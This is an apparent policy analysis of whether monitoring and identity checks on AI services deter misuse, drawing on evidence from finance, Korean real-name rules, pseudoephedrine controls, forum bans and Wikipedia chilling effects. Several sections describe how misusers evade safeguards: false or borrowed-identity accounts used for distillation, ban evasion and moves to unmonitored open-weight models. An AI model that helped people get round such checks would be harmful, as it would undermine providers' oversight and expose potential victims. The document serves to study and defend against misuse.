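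OpenAI's descriptions of its system for detecting returning users don't include how many it catches. The company could estimate this by having its own testers try to return after a staged ban and counting how many the system recognises. Real offenders have more reason to be careful than testers, so the result would be an upper limit on the share of offenders caught, but the company could still use it to correct its recorded return rate.

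The same tests would help with a randomised trial of ban notices, in which half of the banned users also learn that the company looks for new accounts and reports serious cases to the police. Warned users may hide better instead of staying away, so the company would need to compare how often its system recognises testers who have read each version of the notice.

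## Would identity checks make monitoring deter more?

Identity checks would probably make a ban harder to escape, because someone who has shown a passport can't sign up again with just a new email address. But in other industries, these checks have mostly changed the behaviour of casual users, while people with more to gain found a seller who didn't ask or used somebody else's name.

### Why a verified name should help

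Without identity checks, a ban costs a misuser no more than the price of a new account. Suppose an account costs $5 and the provider detects one act of misuse in ten and closes the account. Each act of misuse then costs 50 cents on average ($5 × 10%). If the provider accepts each identity document only once, a banned user has to find someone else willing to pass the check. That might cost $200, which raises the average cost of each act to $20. This may deter someone who wants a chatbot to write cruel messages about a classmate, but probably not a scammer who takes $1,000 from each victim.

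Verifying a user's name also changes what can happen after a ban. If the provider detects 40% of misuse and can name the user in a tenth of those cases, a user who misuses the model has a 4% chance of being identified. If identity checks let the provider name the user in 90% of those cases, the chance rises to 36% with the same detector. That is just above the 30% threshold that Tyler cites.

The check may also remind a user that the company could find him. He has good reason to think so after holding his passport up to a camera, much as the Danish men had good reason to think the police could find them once the police had their DNA.

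The case for identity checks assumes that a second identity is hard to get and that users who are identified face consequences. If the provider never contacts the police, or the user lives in a country whose police won't act, giving his name adds little to his risk.

### What AI companies check

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* describes users worried about what would happen to their data. As of late 2026, Anthropic still checks people only in a few situations, which it lists as access to certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity checks" and other safety or compliance measures. It doesn't name the capabilities. It rejects scans, screenshots and digital IDs. An outside firm, Persona Identities, collects and keeps the images. Anthropic can consult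 them, for instance to review an appeal, but says it stores no copies.

OpenAI had started with organisations a year earlier. In April 2025 it introduced a "Verified Organization" status that unlocks advanced models for software developers, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Under the current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access. The argument for identity checks depends on this limit, because without it a banned user could verify a new account with the same passport.

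In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), the analyst Avivah Litan points out that OpenAI verifies the organisation, not each user. This leaves most users unnamed. If 500 people work behind one verified account, the provider may know the name of only one. Anyone who fails the check also keeps the access they already had.

OpenAI's ordinary models refuse some computer security requests, because finding a flaw in a program can help its owner repair it or an intruder exploit it. Its trusted-access scheme, now called Daybreak, gives approved users models that refuse less. Individuals must pass a government ID check, and since 1 September 2026 they must also sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). Anyone without one drops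 back to ordinary access. This makes it harder to steal a trusted account or lend it to a stranger online.

Identity verification alone gives users less access to OpenAI's stronger models. An individual can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, but Blue alone doesn't reduce refusals on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Reducing those refusals requires the higher tier, Daybreak Red, and only businesses can apply for it. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. OpenAI also forbids approved customers from reselling access or building it into products for outsiders. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the identity requirements are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards.

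Anthropic similarly restricts access to one of two versions of the same model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests. Only approved organisations got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme had just grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Access to Mythos is still restricted in late 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes verification programmes that give "vetted organizations" access and to which security teams can apply.

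### What the law requires

American law doesn't seem to require AI companies to check who their users are. The nearest attempt was a rule the US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 for cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet. It would have required them to identify their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. The proposal stemmed from two executive orders, from January 2021 and October 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?*, 2024). Foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*).

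In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the trade group i2Coalition asked for a lighter duty that would let cloud companies rely on what customers certify about their own AI models. Customers with something to hide could sign such a statement as easily as honest customers could.

The department appears never to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed and not enacted, and President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025. That May, the department announced that it would withdraw a separate rule on exports of AI technology. A lawyer argued in National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* that after this withdrawal, no American export control would restrict the sale of cloud computing. A January 2025 rule did create a "Know Your Customer" form, but it doesn't concern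 people who use a chatbot. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the form as part of the controls on making advanced chips.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but identity checks are not their focus. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws' requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Identity checks on AI services are therefore largely company policy, which a company can loosen at any time.

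### Checking everyone, or only some

A company could verify all its users or only those who want a risky capability. Checking everyone would cover more kinds of misuse. A romance scammer needs only fluent, friendly messages, which he can get from any model, so Daybreak's rules don't apply to him. A universal check might also have linked the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account to the banned one.

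The more people a service checks, the more honest users it wrongly locks out. Suppose one honest person in 100 fails the check because of a blurred photo or an unusual document. A service that verifies 100 million users would shut out a million of them. If it verified only the 100,000 who asked for advanced security tools, it would turn away 1,000, and they could still use the ordinary model.

Checks on risky capabilities also incapacitate people outside the scheme, who can't get the capability whether or not they fear being caught. Deterrence applies only to the people inside. They know they have given their names, and they may lose a job or a professional reputation, so they resemble the offenders in the programmes that reduced reoffending. But they are mostly security professionals with lawful work, so if few of them misuse the model, that may only show that the company picked honest people.

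Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of copying by a rival developer, none involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is weak evidence that restricted access deters misuse, because anyone could use Fable without joining a vetting programme, and it came out only in June, late in the period. Fable's built-in refusals may explain the result better than identity checks do. The company also chose the cases because they were notable, so they aren't a sample of all misuse.

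### Anonymous companies

Finance has much longer experience with these rules. Criminals use shell companies, which have no real business of their own, to hide who controls money. Under international standards, agents who set up companies should therefore find out who the real owner is.

In *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether agents do this. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 agents in 182 countries, randomly varying the wording. Some emails hinted at corruption or a link to terrorism, some mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money for confidentiality.

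Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no documents at all. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding agents of the rules made them no more likely to comply, and offering them extra payment made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

The experiment measured how easily a criminal could buy anonymity, not how much money laundering the rules prevented. Still, it shows why a rule on paper may achieve little, because the buyer needs only one careless seller. Even if 90% of agents refused, someone who emailed 20 of them would have an 88% chance of finding at least one who agreed (1 − 0.9²⁰).

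Thousands of agents can register a company, but only a handful of developers offer the strongest AI models, so a banned user would find it harder to shop around for one. If all of these developers checked identities equally well, the user would have no comparable hosted service to switch to. If one didn't, banned users could switch to it, and the other developers' checks would be much less effective.

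### Real names and age checks

South Korea tried identity checks on ordinary online speech. From July 2007, websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors had to verify people's identity before letting them comment, and in 2009 the government extended the rule to sites with more than 100,000. Users could still post under a nickname that only the site could connect to them. An AI provider with verified accounts would work the same way.

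The Korean communications regulator reported that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total to 13.0%. Without a comparison group, a change that small is weak evidence of an effect. Daegon Cho, Soodong Kim and Alessandro Acquisti (2012) found a larger effect in online discussions, where swearing and similar abuse fell by as much as 30% overall. The drop came mainly from people who commented once or twice, while frequent commenters hardly changed.

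Some activity moved outside the law's reach. In 2009 YouTube disabled uploads and comments on its Korean site rather than verify users' identities, but Koreans could get around this by selecting another country in their settings. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in August 2012, partly because illegal posts had not fallen significantly and users had moved to foreign sites that the law didn't cover.

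Age checks on pornography sites have had a more visible effect. Louisiana began requiring them in January 2023, and many American states followed. David Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to compare each of these states with a mix of states without such a law, weighted to match its earlier search pattern. Three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub, which complied, were 51% lower than expected. Searches for a large rival that did not comply were 48% higher, and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, were 24% higher.

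These percentages have different bases and measure searches rather than visits, so subtracting one from another wouldn't show how many people gave up. Pornhub also blocked several states instead of checking ages there, so part of the fall came from the blocking rather than from reluctance to show ID. Even so, much of the demand clearly moved. Most of the people searching were presumably adults doing something lawful, so avoiding an identity check isn't a sign of bad intentions.

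### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

The closest parallel to identity checks on a risky capability may be the rules for buying pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that can be made into methamphetamine. Almost all buyers want it for a cold. Since September 2006, US federal law has required customers to show photo ID and sign a logbook, and has limited how much each person can buy.

The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the results in 2013. Police found fewer methamphetamine laboratories at first, but the number rose again after 2007, partly because groups formed in which each person bought a legal amount and pooled it. Many states then linked their logbooks electronically, so a customer who had reached the limit at one pharmacy could not buy more at another. The review found that this blocked many sales but did not reduce the number of laboratories, because each member of a group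 was a real customer with a genuine ID.

Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further than identity checks and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, which is used to make methamphetamine. Discoveries of methamphetamine laboratories in the two states fell by more than 90% from their earlier peaks. Several of Oregon's neighbours also saw steep falls without requiring prescriptions, so the rule can't explain all of the decline.

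Carlos Dobkin, Nancy Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg (2014), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimated that state restrictions on over-the-counter sales of methamphetamine precursors cut the number of laboratories by 36% but left methamphetamine consumption unchanged. Imports, mostly from Mexico, could replace what local laboratories no longer made. The restrictions still had a benefit even without reducing drug use, since home laboratories explode and poison the people who live nearby.

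A pseudoephedrine logbook is like a check that asks every AI user for ID and then watches each account separately. It stops one person from buying too much but misses ten people acting together. A prescription is more like Daybreak Red or the Mythos programme, because somebody has to decide that the customer has a legitimate need. The Oregon and Mississippi results suggest that requiring prescriptions restricts supply more, but it also means that people who want the drug for a blocked nose have to see a doctor.

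### False accounts on AI services

The largest documented use of false accounts on AI services has been for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic forbids others from doing it with Claude, and doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The table shows the distillation that Anthropic attributes to Chinese developers. An exchange is one prompt and its answer.

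| Period | Attributed to | False accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Alibaba | About 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| May to July 2026 | Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Over 151 million |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which also describes one reselling network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The second row comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, which draws on a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives nearly the same counts. The last row comes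 from The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the rows can't be added together.

Bans alone didn't stop these campaigns. Anthropic reported that whenever it closed an account, a new one took its place. In February it said it had tightened verification for the kinds of account that false customers most often used, but within about two months somebody was running a similar number of accounts again. The extra checks may still have helped, because there might have been more accounts without them. The company also had not extended checks to everyone.

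A company that strictly limits each person to one account also has to limit what each account can do. At $200 for each borrowed identity, 25,000 accounts would cost $5 million, which a large technology company could afford. Finding 25,000 people with acceptable documents would probably be the greater obstacle. But the last row of the table shows far more exchanges from a seventh as many accounts, and identities for those would cost only about $700,000 at the same price.

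Anonymity was not the main problem either. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it could do little to these people beyond closing accounts and publishing the names of their employers. Identifying users makes misuse riskier for them only if someone can penalize them.

Making each account less useful did help. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had reduced the data harvested by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the reduction to limits on access to Claude's reasoning, the text it produces before its final answer. In Becker's model, these limits lower the gain, *G*, without changing the chance of being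 caught. They incapacitate more than they deter, and they work on people the company has never identified.

### Breaches, missing documents and borrowed names

Companies that collect identity documents can leak them, and users can't change their faces afterward as they would a stolen password. In July 2011, four years into South Korea's real-name rule, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular Korean sites run by one company. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs might have leaked through a contractor. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports similar worries about Persona, which also checks ages for Discord and Roblox.

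Anthropic replies that its contracts restrict what Persona may do with the data, and that it doesn't train models on it. A company could go further by keeping only a scrambled code made from the document number and deleting the images. It could still recognise a banned person who tried to verify again, so a ban would be as hard to get around as before. But it could no longer give the police a name, so it would lose the rise from 4% to 36% in the earlier example. How much identity data a company needs depends on whether it wants to keep banned users out or make arrests more likely.

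The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people lack official proof of identity, and others have documents that the software can't read. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer says that the system failed to match a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese to an account in English, and then wouldn't accept a passport. Another post, *Organization could not be verified*, reports that a passport, a driving licence and a national ID all failed. Two complaints aren't enough to show how common the problem is. But OpenAI states that staff can't manually override a result, so an honest person whose documents are rejected may have no remedy.

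The usual reply is that people who fail a check keep their ordinary access. This is a good answer while companies require checks only for advanced capabilities, but it would not be if they checked everyone.

The most important objection for deterrence is that people can forge or borrow identities. Asking for the original document and a live selfie makes forgery harder, though image generators are making convincing fakes easier to produce. An imperfect check is still useful if it makes misuse more trouble than it's worth to a casual misuser. Borrowing is harder to prevent, because the document and the face are both real.

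Identity checks can also turn suspicion on the wrong person. Suppose that 1% of a million verified accounts use a borrowed name, so the system looks 99% reliable. Suppose also that 100 accounts are planning serious crimes, and that half of them use borrowed names because people planning crimes have the most to hide. If the provider reports all 100 to the police, 50 of the names will belong to people who lent or sold their identity, or had it stolen. A company that verifies its users will therefore still need other evidence, such as payment records or the content of the conversations, before it tells the police who used an account.

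## Do deterred users stop or move to unmonitored tools?

A person who fears detection on one AI service can stop, or switch to another company's model or one that runs on their own computer. Criminologists call the second response displacement, a term that also covers offenders who change the place, time, victim or method of a crime. If every deterred user switched, a provider could monitor its own service perfectly without preventing any harm.

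Protecting one place sometimes reduces crime in unprotected places nearby instead of pushing it there, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. One likely reason is that offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends. A thief who hears about new cameras in one car park may avoid the next one too, and a scammer banned from ChatGPT might assume that Anthropic also has his details.

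### Crime in the places nearby

The criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier, such as better locks or lighting. In 102 of the evaluations they could look for displacement and diffusion, and they made 574 checks. They found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%, so nearly half showed neither. In 13 evaluations they could also compare the amount of crime displaced with the amount prevented, and the amount displaced was usually smaller.

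According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, the 26% is the share of results that two reviewers judged "consistent with" displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. They judged diffusion the same way, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how often each occurs. Later reviews of policing had similar findings, though. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* reports that displacement is rarely total, and *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, which covers 43 studies of larger areas, found that it was not common.

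The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) explains that much crime depends on easy opportunities. Many offenders who lose an easy target give up instead of looking for another victim or method.

These reviews mostly cover streets and buildings, where moving takes time and the next place may be unfamiliar. An AI user can open a rival service in another browser tab. People did move in the cases where a substitute was easy to reach. American searches for a pornography site without age checks rose as searches for Pornhub fell, and Mexican methamphetamine replaced what home laboratories had stopped making. How much misuse moves to other tools probably depends on how easy they are to reach and how well they work.

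### Online communities that moved after a ban

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two Reddit communities that set up their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntary celibates, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, from posting. The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after.

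Members of r/The_Donald and r/Incels could be identified on the new sites only if they had kept their Reddit usernames. 8,651 people from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels had done so, or 11% and 1.6% of those who had posted on Reddit. The true shares are higher, because some people changed their names. But even if every account on the new sites belonged to a former member, at most 48% of r/The_Donald and 13% of r/Incels had moved.

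The users who moved had been unusually active. The 286 recognised members of r/Incels had written about a quarter of its posts, and the 11% from r/The_Donald had written more than a third. Counting only the number of users who moved would therefore badly understate their share of each community's activity.

Total daily posts still dropped by 55% for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels. The recognised followers typically posted about 43% and 31% less than before, respectively. The most active quarter of them posted at roughly a quarter of their earlier rate, though people chosen for an unusually busy period tend to post less in the next one anyway.

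Right after the r/The_Donald group moved, the share of posts that software rated as toxic rose by 42% among those mentioning its usual targets, such as Democrats, then declined slowly. In the Incels group, the share did not change significantly. If the 42% rise applied to all posts, a 55% fall in posting would still leave about 36% fewer toxic posts. But a smaller, angrier group could do more damage than you would expect from its number of posts.

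Users displaced by bans can harm people on the sites they move to. Voat, a Reddit-like site, received users after several waves of bans. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) found that toxicity doubled in its largest general community, a humour forum. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) found that 15.6% of affected users left Reddit after its "Great Ban" of 2020, which closed about 2,000 communities. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, but about 5% became much more toxic.

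*Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) studied a forum for men trying to leave misogynist movements. After Reddit banned r/Braincels, an incel community, 46 more of its users than expected appeared on the forum, nearly double the usual number. This is encouraging, but it involves very few people.

People who misuse AI may move more readily than these communities did, because a chatbot, unlike a forum, is just as useful when few others move with them.

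### How good the alternatives are

A user who moves to another monitored service may still be caught there. OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to a group whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI had closed the year before. It isn't clear whether the group switched because of the ban or had used both companies' models all along. The group lost its accounts with both companies, but OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings.

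Users escape monitoring more completely by running an open-weight model on a private computer, since no provider sees the prompts. Misuse that moves there adds to the unmonitored share in the earlier formula for overall detection, and only a victim, an informant or a police search is likely to reveal it.

A user who moves to an open-weight model to avoid monitoring may have to accept a weaker model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models on 3 December 2026 by finding when a public closed model had first reached the best open model's score. The research group Epoch AI has made similar comparisons, including Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking.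 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, assessed one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on both general ability and hacking.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best models since January | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
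| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

An open model a few months behind closed models can still be much less capable if closed models have just improved sharply. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It was also tested on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the flaws on average.

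However, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal without approved access gets the public versions, which refuse many hacking requests, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The practical gap between the open and closed models is therefore smaller for that criminal than the tests suggest, and the open model may already be the better tool for some tasks.

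Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws. Only selected partners had access then, but by October Epoch AI ranked it as the leading open-weight model on hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October finding that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

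Price won't keep many people on the monitored services. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The strongest open models are too large for an ordinary home computer, so users must rent hardware or pay a hosting company, which leaves a record and may subject them to monitoring again. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year.

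### Operators who use several models

Some groups don't have to switch tools, because they already use several models. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly finding operators who seemed to do this. One cluster of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for help with phishing emails and malicious software, and asked how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI could not confirm whether they used DeepSeek this way.

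ChatGPT refused to help the user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user also described a larger operation that ran two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own machines. OpenAI found posts matching the campaign online, with memes that ChatGPT apparently hadn't made. The refusal had at most inconvenienced the operators. The campaign reached few people, but probably not because the operators lacked a good model. By the user's account, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, and some of its YouTube videos had single-digit views.

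These cases also suggest that hosted models still offer something open ones don't. The same user asked ChatGPT to polish status reports even though the operation had models that outsiders couldn't monitor. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better or was easier to use. If misusers cared mainly about avoiding detection, few would still use ChatGPT.

This doesn't show that most misusers stay. OpenAI can describe only people who used its service, so its reports miss anyone who moved entirely to an open model. Axios also mentions that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

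### Abuse images, scams and hacking

Displacement is most serious for child abuse images, because offenders don't need the newest model to make them and no provider monitors the open tools. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove such material online, assessed 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open-source video models became much more widely available that year. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, reports that 65% of the videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

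IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports 8,029 AI-generated images and videos for 2025, up 14%. Subtracting the videos leaves about 4,600 still images, down about a third from roughly 7,000 the year before. Offenders may have switched from images to videos, but the foundation warns that its figures depend partly on where its analysts look. The figures also don't show how many items came from open tools, or whether any makers had left a monitored service.

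Monitoring software on an offender's own device, which caught Adam Evans, works whichever tool he uses, but only people under supervision have it.

For image abuse, stricter monitoring by the large companies may mostly move determined offenders to other tools, but it can still stop casual ones. Finding an open model, getting it to run and learning to use it takes some effort and skill, and someone acting on impulse may not bother. The decoy trials suggest that a small interruption turns some of these people back, but people who already know how to use an open tool face no such interruption.

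Scams fall somewhere in between. An open model can write a flirtatious message or translate a reply, yet OpenAI was still finding scammers in Cambodia on ChatGPT a year after it first reported banning some there. Suppose monitoring prevents 100 scams a month on one service, and 40 of them reappear on an open model. Victims' losses fall by the equivalent of 60 scams if those 40 earn as much as before, or 80 if they earn half as much.

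The case for monitoring is stronger where misuse requires the most capable models, as in difficult hacking. Users who leave monitored tools have to work with models several months older, and AISI treats that gap as time for defenders to repair their systems. This benefit comes more from denying users the capability, through bans, refusals and restricted access to the strongest models, than from fear of being caught. It is also temporary, because open models will probably reach the same level within a year.

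Monitoring that frightens users into moving to unmonitored tools may leave the danger unchanged and remove the chance to report it. If the Florida man had described his plan to kill his former girlfriend to a model running on his own laptop, OpenAI would have had nothing to report.

### How to measure the net effect

A provider can't measure displacement from its own records, because an account goes quiet whether its user stopped or moved to another tool. Providers could learn more by cooperating. For example, one provider could warn a random 1,000 of 2,000 flagged users that it is watching them closely. If it records 300 new violations by the warned users over three months and 500 by the rest, the warning seems to have prevented 200. Other providers could then check for the same 2,000 people using scrambled phone numbers or payment details. If they find 110 violations by the warned users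 and 50 by the others, about 60 violations have moved, so the warning prevented at most 140.

The actual reduction in misuse may be smaller than the trial's estimate, because the trial doesn't capture activity on open models. Police could help fill that gap by recording which tools they find on the devices of people arrested for AI-related offences, and whether those people had earlier bans. These records would still leave out anyone the police never catch.

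For scams, researchers could use decoys, which worked for denial-of-service attacks. The decoys would be phone numbers and email addresses that exist only to receive fraudulent messages, so they would count scams whichever model wrote them. If one company closed thousands of scam accounts and the messages reaching the decoys fell for a few weeks and then recovered, the scammers had probably found another tool. For abuse images, analysts could search the same sample of sites in the same way every month, so that changes in the count would no longer reflect where they chose to look.

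## How many harmless users does monitoring flag or put off?

Even if none of the deterred misuse moved elsewhere, monitoring could still flag harmless users by mistake or make them afraid to ask a chatbot about an illness or a legal problem. A provider can avoid most of these mistakes by concentrating on known high-risk users, but it then misses misusers who have no record.

### Why a short list makes alarms more reliable

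Suppose a service has a million accounts, and 100 of them belong to dangerous people. Its detector catches 90% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. That gives 90 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only 1.8% of the alarms are correct. If the provider runs the same detector on just 1,000 previously flagged accounts, of which 50 are dangerous, it gets 45 true alarms and about 5 false ones, so 90% are correct. The share rises because one account in 20 is now dangerous, instead of one in 10,000.

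Human reviewers can dismiss most false alarms, but a provider that watches everyone can still ban more harmless people than dangerous ones. If reviewers confirm 80% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, the provider bans 72 dangerous people and 100 harmless ones. If it watches only people on the list, it bans 36 dangerous people and almost no harmless ones.

The 90% figure depends on how the provider made the list. Suppose it listed all 5,090 accounts that set off the detector the first time. A crime novelist whose murder scene triggered an alarm will probably trigger another with the next chapter. If the detector flags half of the harmless users on the list again, it raises 2,500 false alarms and 81 true ones, so only 3% of its alarms are correct. A list is more useful if it is based on evidence other than the detector's alarms, such as a conviction, a victim's complaint or the judgment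 of a reviewer who has read the whole conversation. The provider should also keep the list private, since public registers may leave the people on them with less to lose by offending.

In this example, watching only the listed accounts leaves 50 dangerous ones unwatched, and the real number could be much higher. Sandler, Freeman and Socia (2008) found in *Does a Watched Pot Boil?* that first-time sex offenders accounted for more than 95% of arrests for sexual offences in New York State, though some of them may have had records for other crimes. If dangerous AI users were similar, a list of 1,000 accounts would contain 5 of the 100 dangerous ones, and the detector would catch four or five of them. About half of its alarms would still be right.

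The known share may be higher for AI misuse, because some scammers and propagandists come back after a ban. But a list of banned accounts helps only if the provider recognises these users when they return.

A provider can also watch the listed accounts closely and everyone else lightly. Suppose it requires stronger evidence to flag an unlisted account, and so catches half of the dangerous unlisted accounts and wrongly flags one harmless account in 10,000. Combined with close monitoring of the 1,000 listed accounts, this catches 70 of the 100 dangerous people with about 105 false alarms. Watching everyone closely catches 90, with 5,000 false alarms.

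### Lawful reading after the 2013 disclosures

Monitoring can also affect people it never flags. Lawyers call it a "chilling effect" when people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about the US National Security Agency (NSA), including its collection of data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. This let researchers compare what people looked up before and after they learned of the surveillance.

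Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, chosen using a US government list of terrorism keywords. Average monthly views fell 19%, from 2.78 million before the June 2013 surveillance disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards. He then fitted one trend line to the 17 months before the disclosures and another to the 15 months after, and measured the gap between them.

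| Wikipedia articles | Sudden fall in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | Over 30% |
| 47 on terrorism, leaving out Hamas | 24% |
| 30 on terrorism, rated most sensitive | 26% |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% |
| 34 on infrastructure | About 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Penney left out the article on Hamas because two conflicts in Gaza had sharply increased its readership. The size of the chilling effect depends on the comparison articles. Readership of the most sensitive terrorism articles fell 7 points more than that of the security articles, 11 points more than that of Wikipedia as a whole and 24 points more than that of the infrastructure articles. After Penney corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the fall disappeared for the security articles but not for the terrorism articles.

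Wikipedia's parent organisation later used the study in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the Justice Department hired a statistician to criticise the study. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, pointed out that readership of 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013. Excluding the Hamas article, their combined views peaked in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, so interest may already have been fading. He also objected that Penney's model assumes a single change in June 2013, so it will tend to find one then even if the decline began earlier. He considered the comparison articles unsuitable because their readership had followed a different trend before June.

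Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that views of individual articles are too erratic to judge one by one, and that few people had found four of the articles Salzberg highlighted, such as Nigeria and Pakistan, sensitive. Views of the four most sensitive articles rose until June and then dropped. Three of those articles were about bombs and the fourth was about ammonium nitrate, an ingredient in some bombs. A bombing would lead people to read these articles, so this reply doesn't rule out the Boston explanation.

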